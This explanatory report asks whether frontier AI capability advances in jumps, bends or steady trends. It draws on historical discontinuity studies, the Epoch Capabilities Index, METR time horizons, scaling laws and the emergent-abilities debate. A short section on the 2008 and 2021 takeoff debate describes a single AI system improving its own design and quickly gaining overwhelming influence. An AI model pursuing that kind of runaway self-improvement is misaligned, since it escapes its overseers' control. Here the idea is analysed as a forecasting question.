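# Jumps or steady trends in frontier AI progress, and how leading releases affect competition

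## What is the difference between a jump, a bend and a steady trend?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. They write prose and computer code, answer expert questions and carry out tasks on a computer. Only a few companies build them. OpenAI makes the GPT models, Anthropic the Claude models and Google the Gemini models. Meta and xAI compete with them in the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI compete from China. Every few months one of these companies launches a new flagship, meaning its strongest general model or a new generation of it, and observers argue about whether the launch broke with earlier progress or continued it.

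If the frontier (the best capability that any model has reached so far) improves steadily, a regulator or a competitor can extrapolate the trend to prepare for next year's models. If it jumps, extrapolation is unreliable, and the company that made the jump may be alone at the frontier. Much of the disagreement arises because people use the word "jump" for different events in different measures of progress.

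### How developers build a frontier model

Developers first collect an enormous body of text, images and other material, remove duplicates and filter out harmful content. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict this material piece by piece, which produces a base model. Pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The usual measure at this stage is the pretraining loss, the model's average error when it predicts text held out from training.

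Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers train it further on chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones, until the model follows instructions and solves problems reliably enough to pass their tests. Then they add software (a chat window, web access, filters against harmful requests) and deploy it to customers or only to their own staff. A company can therefore use a model internally for some time before the public hears of it.

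Bengio and colleagues report that developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. They also report that for most of the past decade, developers improved their models mainly by using more computing power for training. Since early 2025, more of the improvement has come from post-training and from letting a model work longer on each problem. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, are an example of this shift.

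### Which quantity jumped?

At least six quantities can change independently: the inputs to a model (computing power, data, money), its pretraining loss, its skill at one task, its aggregate score across many tasks, the best publicly available model, and the effects on the wider world.

A company that opens a new data centre may multiply its computing power in a month while its models' loss falls only a little further along the usual curve. Distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can improve the weaker model a good deal with very little new input. Bengio and colleagues describe how DeepSeek transferred much of the mathematical and coding skill of its large reasoning model, R1, to another model, V3, with fine-tuning that reportedly cost about $10,000. This did not advance the frontier, because R1 already had those skills. A single ability can also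 appear abruptly while the loss falls smoothly, and an average over many abilities can hide the jump. And if a developer keeps a model to itself for a year, improves it month by month and then releases it, the public gets a year of gradual improvement in one day.

Whether an older technology jumped could also depend on what was measured. Grace (2020) reports in *Discontinuous progress in history* that chemical explosives took about a thousand years to go from roughly half the power of TNT, by weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, had about 4,500 times the power of TNT by weight, but she found no clear progress on cost.

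Thresholds are one reason why one measure can jump while a related one rises steadily. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but their speed did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly some 1,600 miles without stopping. When Alcock and Brown made the first non-stop flight in 1919, they travelled at about four times the speed of the fastest liner, and the record reflected sixteen years of improvement all at once. A plot of aircraft speed would have shown nothing unusual that year.

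### Years of progress at the old rate

A trend is the path a quantity would follow if progress continued at its past rate. A jump is a one-time rise above that path, after which the old rate resumes. A bend is a lasting change in the rate.

A new model is a jump if it scores above the value expected for its release date. Its gain over the previous model is not enough to distinguish a jump from a bend or a steady trend. Suppose a capability index rises 10 points a year and developers release a new model every six months. Each model then beats the last by 5 points while staying exactly on the trend.

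Dividing the excess by the old yearly rate turns it into time, which allows comparison between quantities as different as bridge spans and test scores. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of past technologies that its researchers last revised substantially in 2020, rests on this conversion. If a quantity stood at *y*₀ in year *t*₀, had been growing by *r* a year, and reaches *y* in year *t*, then

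jump in years = (*y* − *y*₀) / *r* − (*t* − *t*₀).

In the study's example, a quantity was 600 units five years ago and had been growing by 2 units a year when a new development raised it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate. It took only five, so the development came 95 years earlier than the old trend would have produced it.

The researchers called an excess of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of 100 years or more large. They called a discontinuity robust if they judged that the new point lay clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. These thresholds work for pyramids and ships, but they suit AI less well than the measure itself does. On an index that gains 10 points a year, even a moderate discontinuity would require an excess of at least 100 points, whereas disputes about AI releases usually concern excesses of some months.

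The size of a jump, measured in years of progress, depends on the curve that the analyst fits to the past. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it, which puts it around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But the sizes of warships, the nearest available record, had been growing faster than exponentially. If the analyst instead fits a hyperbola, a curve that rises toward infinity as it approaches a finite date, the *Great Eastern* is only 11 or 13 years ahead.

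### How often past technologies jumped

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas. Twenty contained at least one discontinuity equal to ten years' progress or more, and 15 contained one equal to a hundred years' or more. Excluding cases where the earlier trend was unclear, ten events clearly produced a large discontinuity, including the first transatlantic telegraph, nuclear weapons and the first intercontinental missile. Such jumps accounted for an average of 14% of the total progress in a trend. The researchers treat their frequencies as a loose upper bound because they looked for technologies that seemed likely to have jumped.

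Two of the trends came from AI, and neither contained a discontinuity of ten years. The rating of the best chess program rose so evenly from 1984 to 2018 that Grace singles out a point in 2008, four years ahead of the trend, as eye-catching. AlexNet, the neural network whose win in a 2012 image-recognition contest drew many researchers to deep learning, was also only a few years ahead, and there were just two years of earlier contest results to compare it with. This is weaker evidence for smooth progress than it seems, because a language model four years ahead of its trend would count as a huge jump in any present-day dispute but would be too small to meet the study's lowest threshold.

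In the same work, 15 of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those 15 a sharp change coincided with a discontinuity. The clearest example is superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance when cold enough. In 1987 a new ceramic compound put the record temperature for superconductivity 140 years ahead of its trend, and the record then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, up from 0.41 before. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that somebody should check before relying on it. If it holds, forecasters who see a jump have reason to suspect a bend as well.

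A trend can also bend with hardly any jump. Around the time jet propulsion arrived, the land speed record's average growth rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year, but no single record was ten years ahead of a straight line through the whole series.

### Why a jump and a bend look alike at first

Take again an index that rises 10 points a year, and suppose a new flagship model scores 5 points above the trend line. This could be a pure jump, where the model added half a year of ordinary progress at once and the old rate now resumes. Or the rate could have doubled to 20 points a year six months before the release, with no new model released in the meantime to show the change.

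| Date | Old trend | Pure jump | Rate doubled half a year before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a year before release | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Release | 100 | 105 | 105 |
| Three months after | 102.5 | 107.5 | 110 |
| One year after | 110 | 115 | 125 |

Both explanations put the frontier at 105 on release day. A year later, a pure jump leaves it 5 points above the old trend, still half a year ahead. A doubled rate leaves it 15 points above, a year and a half ahead, with the lead still growing. After three months the two paths differ by only 2.5 points, which is too little to detect if scores have an error of a few points, so outsiders need later releases to tell them apart. The developer may know sooner, because if the rate had doubled, any intermediate versions it tested in the half-year before launch would already lie on the steeper line.

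Some writers confuse bends with jumps. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski, 2026) argues that AI advances through long standstills broken by sudden transitions. It formally defines a transition as a rapid change in the mix of models that people deploy, so a popular product launch could qualify without any gain in ability. As evidence, the paper cites an estimate that progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score per model that the research group Epoch AI derives from many benchmarks, sped up from about 8 to about 15 points a year near April 2024. That change is a bend, and it does not support the idea of standstills because the index was already rising by about 8 points a year.

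### Where the debate began

The debate over whether AI will advance steadily or in a jump predates today's language models. In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argued about it on a blog. Scott Alexander, who read the debate at the time, recounts it in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Hanson expected something like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with many inventors building on one another's work over decades or centuries. Yudkowsky thought a single system might improve its own design and quickly surpass everyone else.

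The participants came to call this passage from minor to overwhelming influence "takeoff", and they disagreed about what counted as slow. According to AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries and "fast" for one lasting minutes to days. In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) took Hanson's side but used a different test. He called takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% in normal times, so even his slow takeoff would be the fastest economic change in history.

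Christiano argued that somebody will build a slightly worse version of any AI first, because it is easier to build. That version would already transform the economy, and investors would see the profit in it and not wait for the better one. Human evolution looks like a counterexample, because chimpanzees have brains much like ours but no industry. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, and that quantities designers try to improve tend to improve smoothly, while neglected ones can jump.

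The historical data tend to support his last point. In the AI Impacts study, trends in features of products, such as the size of ships, had an average of 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.3 for trends closer to a product's purpose. There were only six trends of the second kind, however, and Grace leaves open whether direct effort makes progress smoother.

In September 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano debated this in writing, with Yudkowsky answering the essay passage by passage. He conceded that any advance has precursors and that some part of the process always looks continuous. But he denied that continuous progress in technology implies continuous growth in impact, because a system with 95% of the decisive ideas might have less than 10% of the effect. He compared this to a nuclear pile, in which each generation of neutrons sets off the next. The reaction dies away at a multiplication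 factor of 0.999 but grows without limit at 1.001. Although these factors differ by only 0.2%, after ten thousand generations the first pile has less than a ten-thousandth of its original neutrons and the second has about 22,000 times its original number.

Yudkowsky also pointed to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a modest technical advance that broke the trend in playing strength. In a later conversation with Yudkowsky and Cotra, Christiano said that Yudkowsky still seemed to overestimate that jump, and asked him what he thought a graph of chess-engine quality over time would look like.

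Christiano therefore expected years of visible upheaval before very capable AI arrives, with weaker systems already earning large sums and economic growth far above normal. Yudkowsky expected the economy to look ordinary until then, growing at perhaps 5% a year because regulation and slow adoption would hold new tools back. He also expected research prototypes to be well ahead of anything on sale, and the end to come abruptly.

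World output is an unreliable way to settle this dispute. The essay *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes an economy in which AI improves gradually but is too small a part of the whole to show until late. Suppose AI produces 0.1% of world output and grows tenfold every year, while everything else stands still. Total growth is then 0.9% in the first year, 9% in the second, 82% in the third and 450% in the fourth. The AI sector never leaves its trend, yet by Christiano's test this takeoff is fast. A capability index could not settle the dispute by itself either. Yudkowsky had allowed for smooth precursors, so a straight line on such an index is only weak evidence against him. A flagship model that arrives half a year early is equally weak evidence against Christiano, because his forecast concerned years of economic change.

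## How are successive models put on one scale, and can the scale create or hide a jump?

Analysts can say that a model is five points or six months ahead of a trend only if their scale covers both that model and models from years earlier. A single benchmark (a fixed set of test questions or tasks) rarely covers that range. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, when the best models get nearly everything right and the test no longer separates them. A test can also be too hard to separate weaker models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that GPT-2 and its predecessor would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much better.

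Arguments about jumps therefore tend to rely on one of two longer scales, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) or the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The ECI adapts item response theory, a method for comparing students who took different exams. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, each model has an ability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then

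score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−slope × (ability − difficulty))).

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope sets how fast scores rise with ability around that point. WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, so a model needs about 35 more points of ability to go from 20% to 80%. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, it needs only about 13.

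Epoch estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best fit the scores it has collected. Overlap between tests makes this possible. If an old and a new model both took test A, their results show how far apart they are, and the new model's score on test B then shows how hard B is. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The index later grew to 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The calculation uses no release dates or figures for computing power, so it does not force later models to score higher.

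The fit doesn't determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding 100 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch sets the scale by convention, placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One ECI point is therefore a twentieth of the gap between those two models, and an ECI score is meaningful only relative to other ECI scores.

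Every other model gets a 90% interval, often several points wide, so a lead of two or three points may be noise. Scores can also change after release because Epoch AI refits all models and benchmarks together. Its *FAQ* says a model's value may shift slightly when results for other models come in. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, since few models have yet done well on them. When a strong model does, the refit revises both the benchmark's difficulty and the model's ability, so the size of any jump on release day is provisional.

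A single number can also hide a jump in one skill. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, than their overall ability predicted, and several of them did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images.

### A steady gain that looks like a jump

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.3, and the frontier rises by 15 points a year, with a new model every four months.

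| Month | Ability | Score | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | 5% | |
| 4 | 145 | 18% | 13 |
| 8 | 150 | 50% | 32 |
| 12 | 155 | 82% | 32 |
| 16 | 160 | 95% | 13 |

Anyone who followed only this benchmark would see a slow start, two breakthroughs and then a slowdown, although ability rose by exactly five points each time. The same curve can also hide a real jump. If a developer made eight months of progress in one release, going from 165 to 175, its score would rise only from 98.9% to 99.9%.

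The example is steeper than the two benchmarks above. At 15 points a year, a score climbs from 20% to 80% in about seven months in the example, compared with ten on ARC-AGI and 28 on WeirdML. But compression near the top is common in practice. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) found that the five best coding models differed by only 1.3 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified but by 9.1 on a test of scientific reasoning.

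The harness, the software that connects a model to a test and manages what it sees and remembers, can also change the model's score. ARC-AGI-3, a later benchmark in the ARC series, places a model in unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used context-management features designed by OpenAI. The foundation uses the 62.7% score to compare Astra with other models.

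The logistic formula allows a rough comparison of these two gains in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of success to failure. Going from Opus 4.6 to Astra added 5.8, and changing the harness added another 6.4. Small changes in scores this close to 0% or 100% shift the log-odds a lot. If the score with the new harness had been 99.5%, for example, the harness would have added only 4.8. Even so, on this benchmark the tooling mattered about as much as seven months of new models.

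The shape of the test curve probably does not explain the whole rise from Opus 4.6 to Astra. With the example's slope of 0.3, a rise of 5.8 log-odds would require about 19 points of ability, or 15 months of progress at the assumed rate, but Astra came out only seven months after Opus 4.6. Either ARC-AGI-3 has a much steeper curve than the example, or models improved faster at this kind of puzzle than in general.

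### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes people. METR researcher David Rein says in the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that the aim was a vertical axis that could track progress for longer than any one benchmark. The shortest tasks take seconds, such as choosing which of several files probably contains a password. Writing a short script to process a data file takes minutes. Repairing a neural network with scrambled embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words) takes an engineer about eight hours.

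METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt the tasks. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which keeps one very slow attempt from dominating. Where it has no successful attempt, a researcher estimates the time. A model then tries each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its success rate. METR (2026) gives the formula, which for a task of length *t* is equivalent to

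success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β).

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1 and about a tenth if β is 0.6. This model is mathematically almost the same as the ECI, except that METR measures each task's difficulty by how long it takes people, while Epoch infers it from the scores.

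METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to self-contained tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take people new to the project two hours. It does not mean that the model works for two hours, or that it can do everything a person can do in that time.

### What can move a time horizon without a better model

Because the curve has a fixed shape, results on easy tasks affect the estimate for hard ones. When METR rescored all of Opus 4.6's attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the model's estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its scores had improved. Its few failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve and moved the 50% point to longer tasks.

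The choice of tasks matters more. When METR left out the tasks whose details are public, Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because of a handful of research-engineering tasks on which it had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on these tasks. Earlier, in January 2026, METR moved to a larger task suite and new testing software. METR (2026) reported that this change lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. This made the trend between them steeper, although the models themselves had not changed.

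A time horizon can also rise quickly where longer tasks are hardly any harder. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty barely rose. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. By Rein's rough dating, frontier models passed through the upper part of this range in 2023 and early 2024, so some of the growth in their time horizons then may have required little real improvement. In Fithian's fit, difficulty rises almost evenly above 30 minutes, so later growth does not have this problem.

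METR's suite has few tasks long enough to measure the most capable models. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails as well as tasks that it usually passes. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR says that none takes over 30. Estimates in this range therefore depend on a few results, and the task lengths are themselves uncertain. METR found that 20% of its researchers' estimates were off by more than a factor of four. For these reasons, it calls readings above 16 hours unreliable. Two models above that point could differ greatly in ability but receive similar time horizons, so the scale can hide a jump there.

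The warning applied to the suite METR used before 20 November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer. In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. A suite with many such tasks would presumably have shown a lower frontier all along.

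### Do equal steps on the scale mean equal gains?

Both measures face a deeper objection. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) argues that nobody has a scale on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement. A thermometer provides this for temperature, but a pupil who gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test is not 50% better at maths than one who gets 4. Such scores can rank models, but claims that a model was a big leap, or that progress has sped up, need a scale with equal steps.

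How large a jump looks on METR's time horizon depends on the axis. METR put Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 at 719. If capability is proportional to minutes, that one update was a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic axis, it was 1.3 doublings. Lewis prefers the logarithmic axis because the time people need for a task seems to grow exponentially with its difficulty, but he doubts that equal steps even on this axis are equal gains in capability.

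In the ECI, the logistic curve determines which increases in ability count as equal. Epoch assumes that a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark takes half as large an increase in ability as a rise from 50% to 88%. A different curve would space the models differently, and Ho and colleagues found that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted their data about as well as the logistic curve. Lewis considers this a minor problem because the overall picture looks similar even if one replaces the scores with ranks.

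He worries more about the assumption that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape, because the benchmarks have changed along with the models. Around 2024, developers introduced reasoning models and researchers introduced many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Benchmarks from 2024 onward have curves about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones. If the fit does not fully correct for this, steady progress could appear as the bend that the ECI shows in 2024.

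The time horizon may have a similar break where the type of task changes. METR's suite combines 66 very short tasks with 157 mostly longer ones and five large research tasks. A long task resembles a chain of short steps, all of which must succeed. If a model improves from 90% to 95% on each step, its success rate on a chain of 20 steps rises from 12% to 36%. Steady improvement will therefore produce faster gains once models have mastered the short tasks and are being measured on the long ones. Lewis finds that progress on METR's suite speeds up near the point where the short tasks end. If he is right, the ECI and the time horizon speed up together because both began to use reasoning tests on reasoning models, so their agreement is weak evidence of a real acceleration.

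WeirdML fits this account, since it is a single benchmark with a shallow slope and shows no acceleration in 2024. But Lewis calls his case far from conclusive. The slopes would look the same if benchmarks had become steeper and the ECI had corrected for this properly.

Epoch claims less than the position Lewis attacks, though some of his criticism still applies. Its FAQ says that equal ECI gains should "in theory" be equally impressive, but that other quantities need not rise in proportion. When the index launched, for example, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, so the same progress can appear as a straight line on an ECI chart and an exponential curve on a time-horizon chart. Ho and colleagues fitted this relationship on about 60% of the models that had both measures and tested it on the rest, and the ECI method explained 85% of the variation in log time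 horizons. This is good evidence that the index tracks something beyond its own benchmarks, but it cannot rule out a distortion that both measures share.

The time-horizon trend has also proved more robust than the individual horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human completion times through the whole calculation. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies all the human times by the same amount shifts the trend line without changing its slope. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which would change the slope.

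Measuring AI by its economic effects would avoid some of these problems, and Lewis thinks such indicators are perhaps the least bad summary. But they can be extrapolated just as carelessly. One reader replied that, on current trends, Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of the world economy in about three years. Workplace evidence can still show what a benchmark leaves out. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that extrapolated time horizons greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete.

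The objection also matters less for some questions. If a rival matches a model's score seven months later, the lag is seven months on any scale that ranks the models in the same order. A scale that stretches gradually can make a steady trend appear to bend over several years, but it cannot create a sudden step between two neighbouring releases. Only an abrupt change in the tests or the tooling, such as ARC-AGI-3's second harness, could do that. Lewis's criticism therefore applies more to the 2024 bend than to a jump at a single release. One way to test whether the scale produced the bend would be to refit the ECI, scoring each model only on benchmarks that existed before its release, and see whether the bend remains.

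## Can smooth gains in training produce sudden new abilities?

A model's average error in pretraining, called its loss, falls smoothly as developers use more computing power. Yet in 2022, researchers reported that some abilities were missing from small models and appeared abruptly in large ones. If both observations are right, a developer could predict its next model's loss accurately and still not know what the model will be able to do.

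### What the scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates a model's pretraining loss to its size and the amount of text it learned from. The best-known version comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced DeepMind's Chinchilla model:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β.

*N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The other letters on the right are constants that researchers estimate from the runs. *E* is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because most sentences can continue in more than one way, so no one can always predict the next word. *A*/*N*^α is the loss added by the network's limited size, and *B*/*D*^β is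 the loss added by limited data. For a network of a given size, more data cannot reduce the loss below *E* + *A*/*N*^α.

Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) notes that α and β are nearly equal in practice. The best ratio of tokens to parameters is therefore almost constant, and the numbers of tokens and parameters should both grow with the square root of the total computation.

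*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula with both exponents set to about 0.353. Its constants (*E* ≈ 1.87, *A* ≈ 521, *B* ≈ 1,488) give these losses for the best split at each budget:

| Training operations | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss | Excess over *E* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.8 × 10²¹ | 7 billion | 137 billion | 2.22 | 0.35 |
| 5.8 × 10²² | 22 billion | 433 billion | 2.10 | 0.23 |
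| 5.8 × 10²³ | 70 billion | 1.37 trillion | 2.03 | 0.16 |
| 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 221 billion | 4.33 trillion | 1.97 | 0.10 |
| 5.8 × 10²⁵ | 700 billion | 13.7 trillion | 1.94 | 0.07 |

Each tenfold increase in computing power removes about a third of the excess loss. The model gives the correct next token a probability of about 13% (as a geometric mean) at a loss of 2.03 and about 14% at 1.97. Even a very large and sudden increase in computing power therefore lowers the loss only modestly.

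The formula's forecasts have limits. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested how well it predicts the results of large training runs from small ones and found that its errors grew with the gap in computing power between them. A new architecture or better data selection can also change the formula's constants. The formula covers only pretraining, so it misses any gains from post-training.

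The law also doesn't predict which abilities a model will have at a given loss, because the loss is an average over every token in a huge body of text. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 10,000, and the probability a model gives those tokens rises from 1% to 99%. The model now uses the skill almost always instead of almost never, but its average loss has fallen by only 0.0005. That drop is about a hundredth of the improvement from the table's third row to its fourth, and too small to notice on a loss curve.

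### The claim of emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They collected published test scores and plotted them against the computing power used in training, without training any new models. Most of the tests used few-shot prompting, in which the model sees a few solved examples and then a new problem.

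"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" includes eight plots, covering five families of models, in which scores stay near random guessing over a wide range of sizes and then rise well above it. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. On Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance. GPT-3's developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later scored above chance with 540 billion parameters and no major change of design.

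The size at which an ability appeared varied between models, however. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which a 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance while LaMDA (137 billion) and GPT-3 (175 billion) did not. They suggest better training data as one possible reason. Training on written instructions at first seemed to help only models with about 68 billion parameters or more, but other researchers soon got similar results with an 11-billion-parameter model.

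The plots also had few points. When critics re-examined the GPT-3 family, they could query only four model sizes, and the largest was 26 times the size of the next. Even a gradual improvement between those two sizes would look like a single step.

### How exact scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring method produces most of these jumps. In many tests an answer counts only if every part of it is right, so success depends on a chain of steps, as it does in METR's long tasks. With accuracy *p* per step and independent errors, an answer of *n* steps is right with probability *p*^*n*. For 20 steps:

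| Accuracy per step | Average number of wrong steps | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

The middle column falls in proportion to the improvement in each step, while the right-hand column stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test exaggerates this effect. At 0.70 per step, the model solves about one problem in 1,250, so it will usually score zero on a 100-problem test and appear unable to do the task at all.

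Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false for real models, so they checked whether the pattern holds anyway. They had GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. The models seemed to acquire arithmetic suddenly when scored on exact answers, but improved smoothly when scored on the number of wrong tokens in the same outputs. With more test problems, even the smallest models did better than chance on exact answers.

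"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examines BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that had supplied many of the claimed cases of sudden new abilities. More than 92% of those cases appeared under exact match or multiple choice scoring, neither of which gives partial credit. On tasks where LaMDA had appeared to jump, the jump disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities. The researchers also created apparent jumps on purpose in image-processing networks that improved smoothly, by counting only reconstructions whose error was below a chosen threshold.

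Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument when they found that loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved among small models whose scores were still flat. But they considered all-or-nothing scoring an incomplete explanation, since some jumps occurred on classification tasks that don't involve a chain of steps. The LaMDA result partly addresses this objection, because a multiple-choice score also changes only when the correct option becomes more probable than the others.

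Even if a jump is a mirage created by the metric, it can matter to users. A program with a single fatal error is of little use to someone who needs it to run, so exact match may be the right score for them. But if the mirage argument is right, developers can have some warning of a jump. A developer that measures accuracy per step can see it rise from 0.80 to 0.90 and expect whole answers to start coming out right. Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that some reported emergent abilities came from the analysis, not that language models can never have them.

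### Abilities that appear below a certain loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models' abilities with their pretraining loss instead of their size. They trained more than 30 models, from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 datasets. Models with the same loss scored about the same, whether they had reached it through larger size or longer training.

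On eight of the datasets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed. These four were two broad sets of exam questions, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese, and two sets of school mathematics problems. Du and colleagues found the same threshold on the exam questions when they used a continuous measure, the probability of the correct answer.

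The Brier score improved while the loss was still above the threshold, but they argue that this didn't indicate ability. With four options, a model that always assigns each one a 25% probability gets a Brier score of 0.75, and the models did no better than that until the loss fell to 2.2. A model that starts out confidently wrong can improve its Brier score just by becoming less confident. This weakens the LaMDA evidence, since a smooth Brier curve may partly reflect a model learning to guess evenly.

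The metric explanation may still account for some of the four cases. Du and colleagues tried the continuous measures only on the exam questions. The mathematics problems, which need several correct steps, were scored by exact match. On the exams, models may have been learning to answer in the required format, but that is probably not the whole explanation, because RACE, a reading test with a similar format, had no threshold.

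Scores rose gradually once loss fell below the threshold, so the finding describes a bend more than a jump. The public would see a jump if the loss of a developer's previous model was above the threshold and the loss of its next model was well below it. The threshold of 2.2 does not apply to other developers' models, because loss depends on the text and on how the developer divides it into tokens. The table of predicted losses above does not show when a model would cross the threshold, because it uses a different body of text.

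### Discrete skills and chance in training

If models learn skills one at a time, the loss can fall smoothly even though each skill arrives suddenly. Michaud and colleagues proposed a theory of this kind in 2023. As Schaeffer and colleagues summarise it, text may consist of many discrete subtasks, or "quanta", and larger networks can learn more of them. A task that needs several of these skills becomes possible only once the network has learned them all.

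Learning skills one at a time can produce a smooth loss curve if common skills come first and a long tail of rare ones follows. Suppose learning skill number *k* lowers the loss by an amount proportional to 1/*k*². After *n* skills, the remaining loss is roughly proportional to 1/*n*, which is a power law like the terms in the scaling formula. Learning the hundredth skill removes only about 1% of the remaining loss, so the curve looks smooth.

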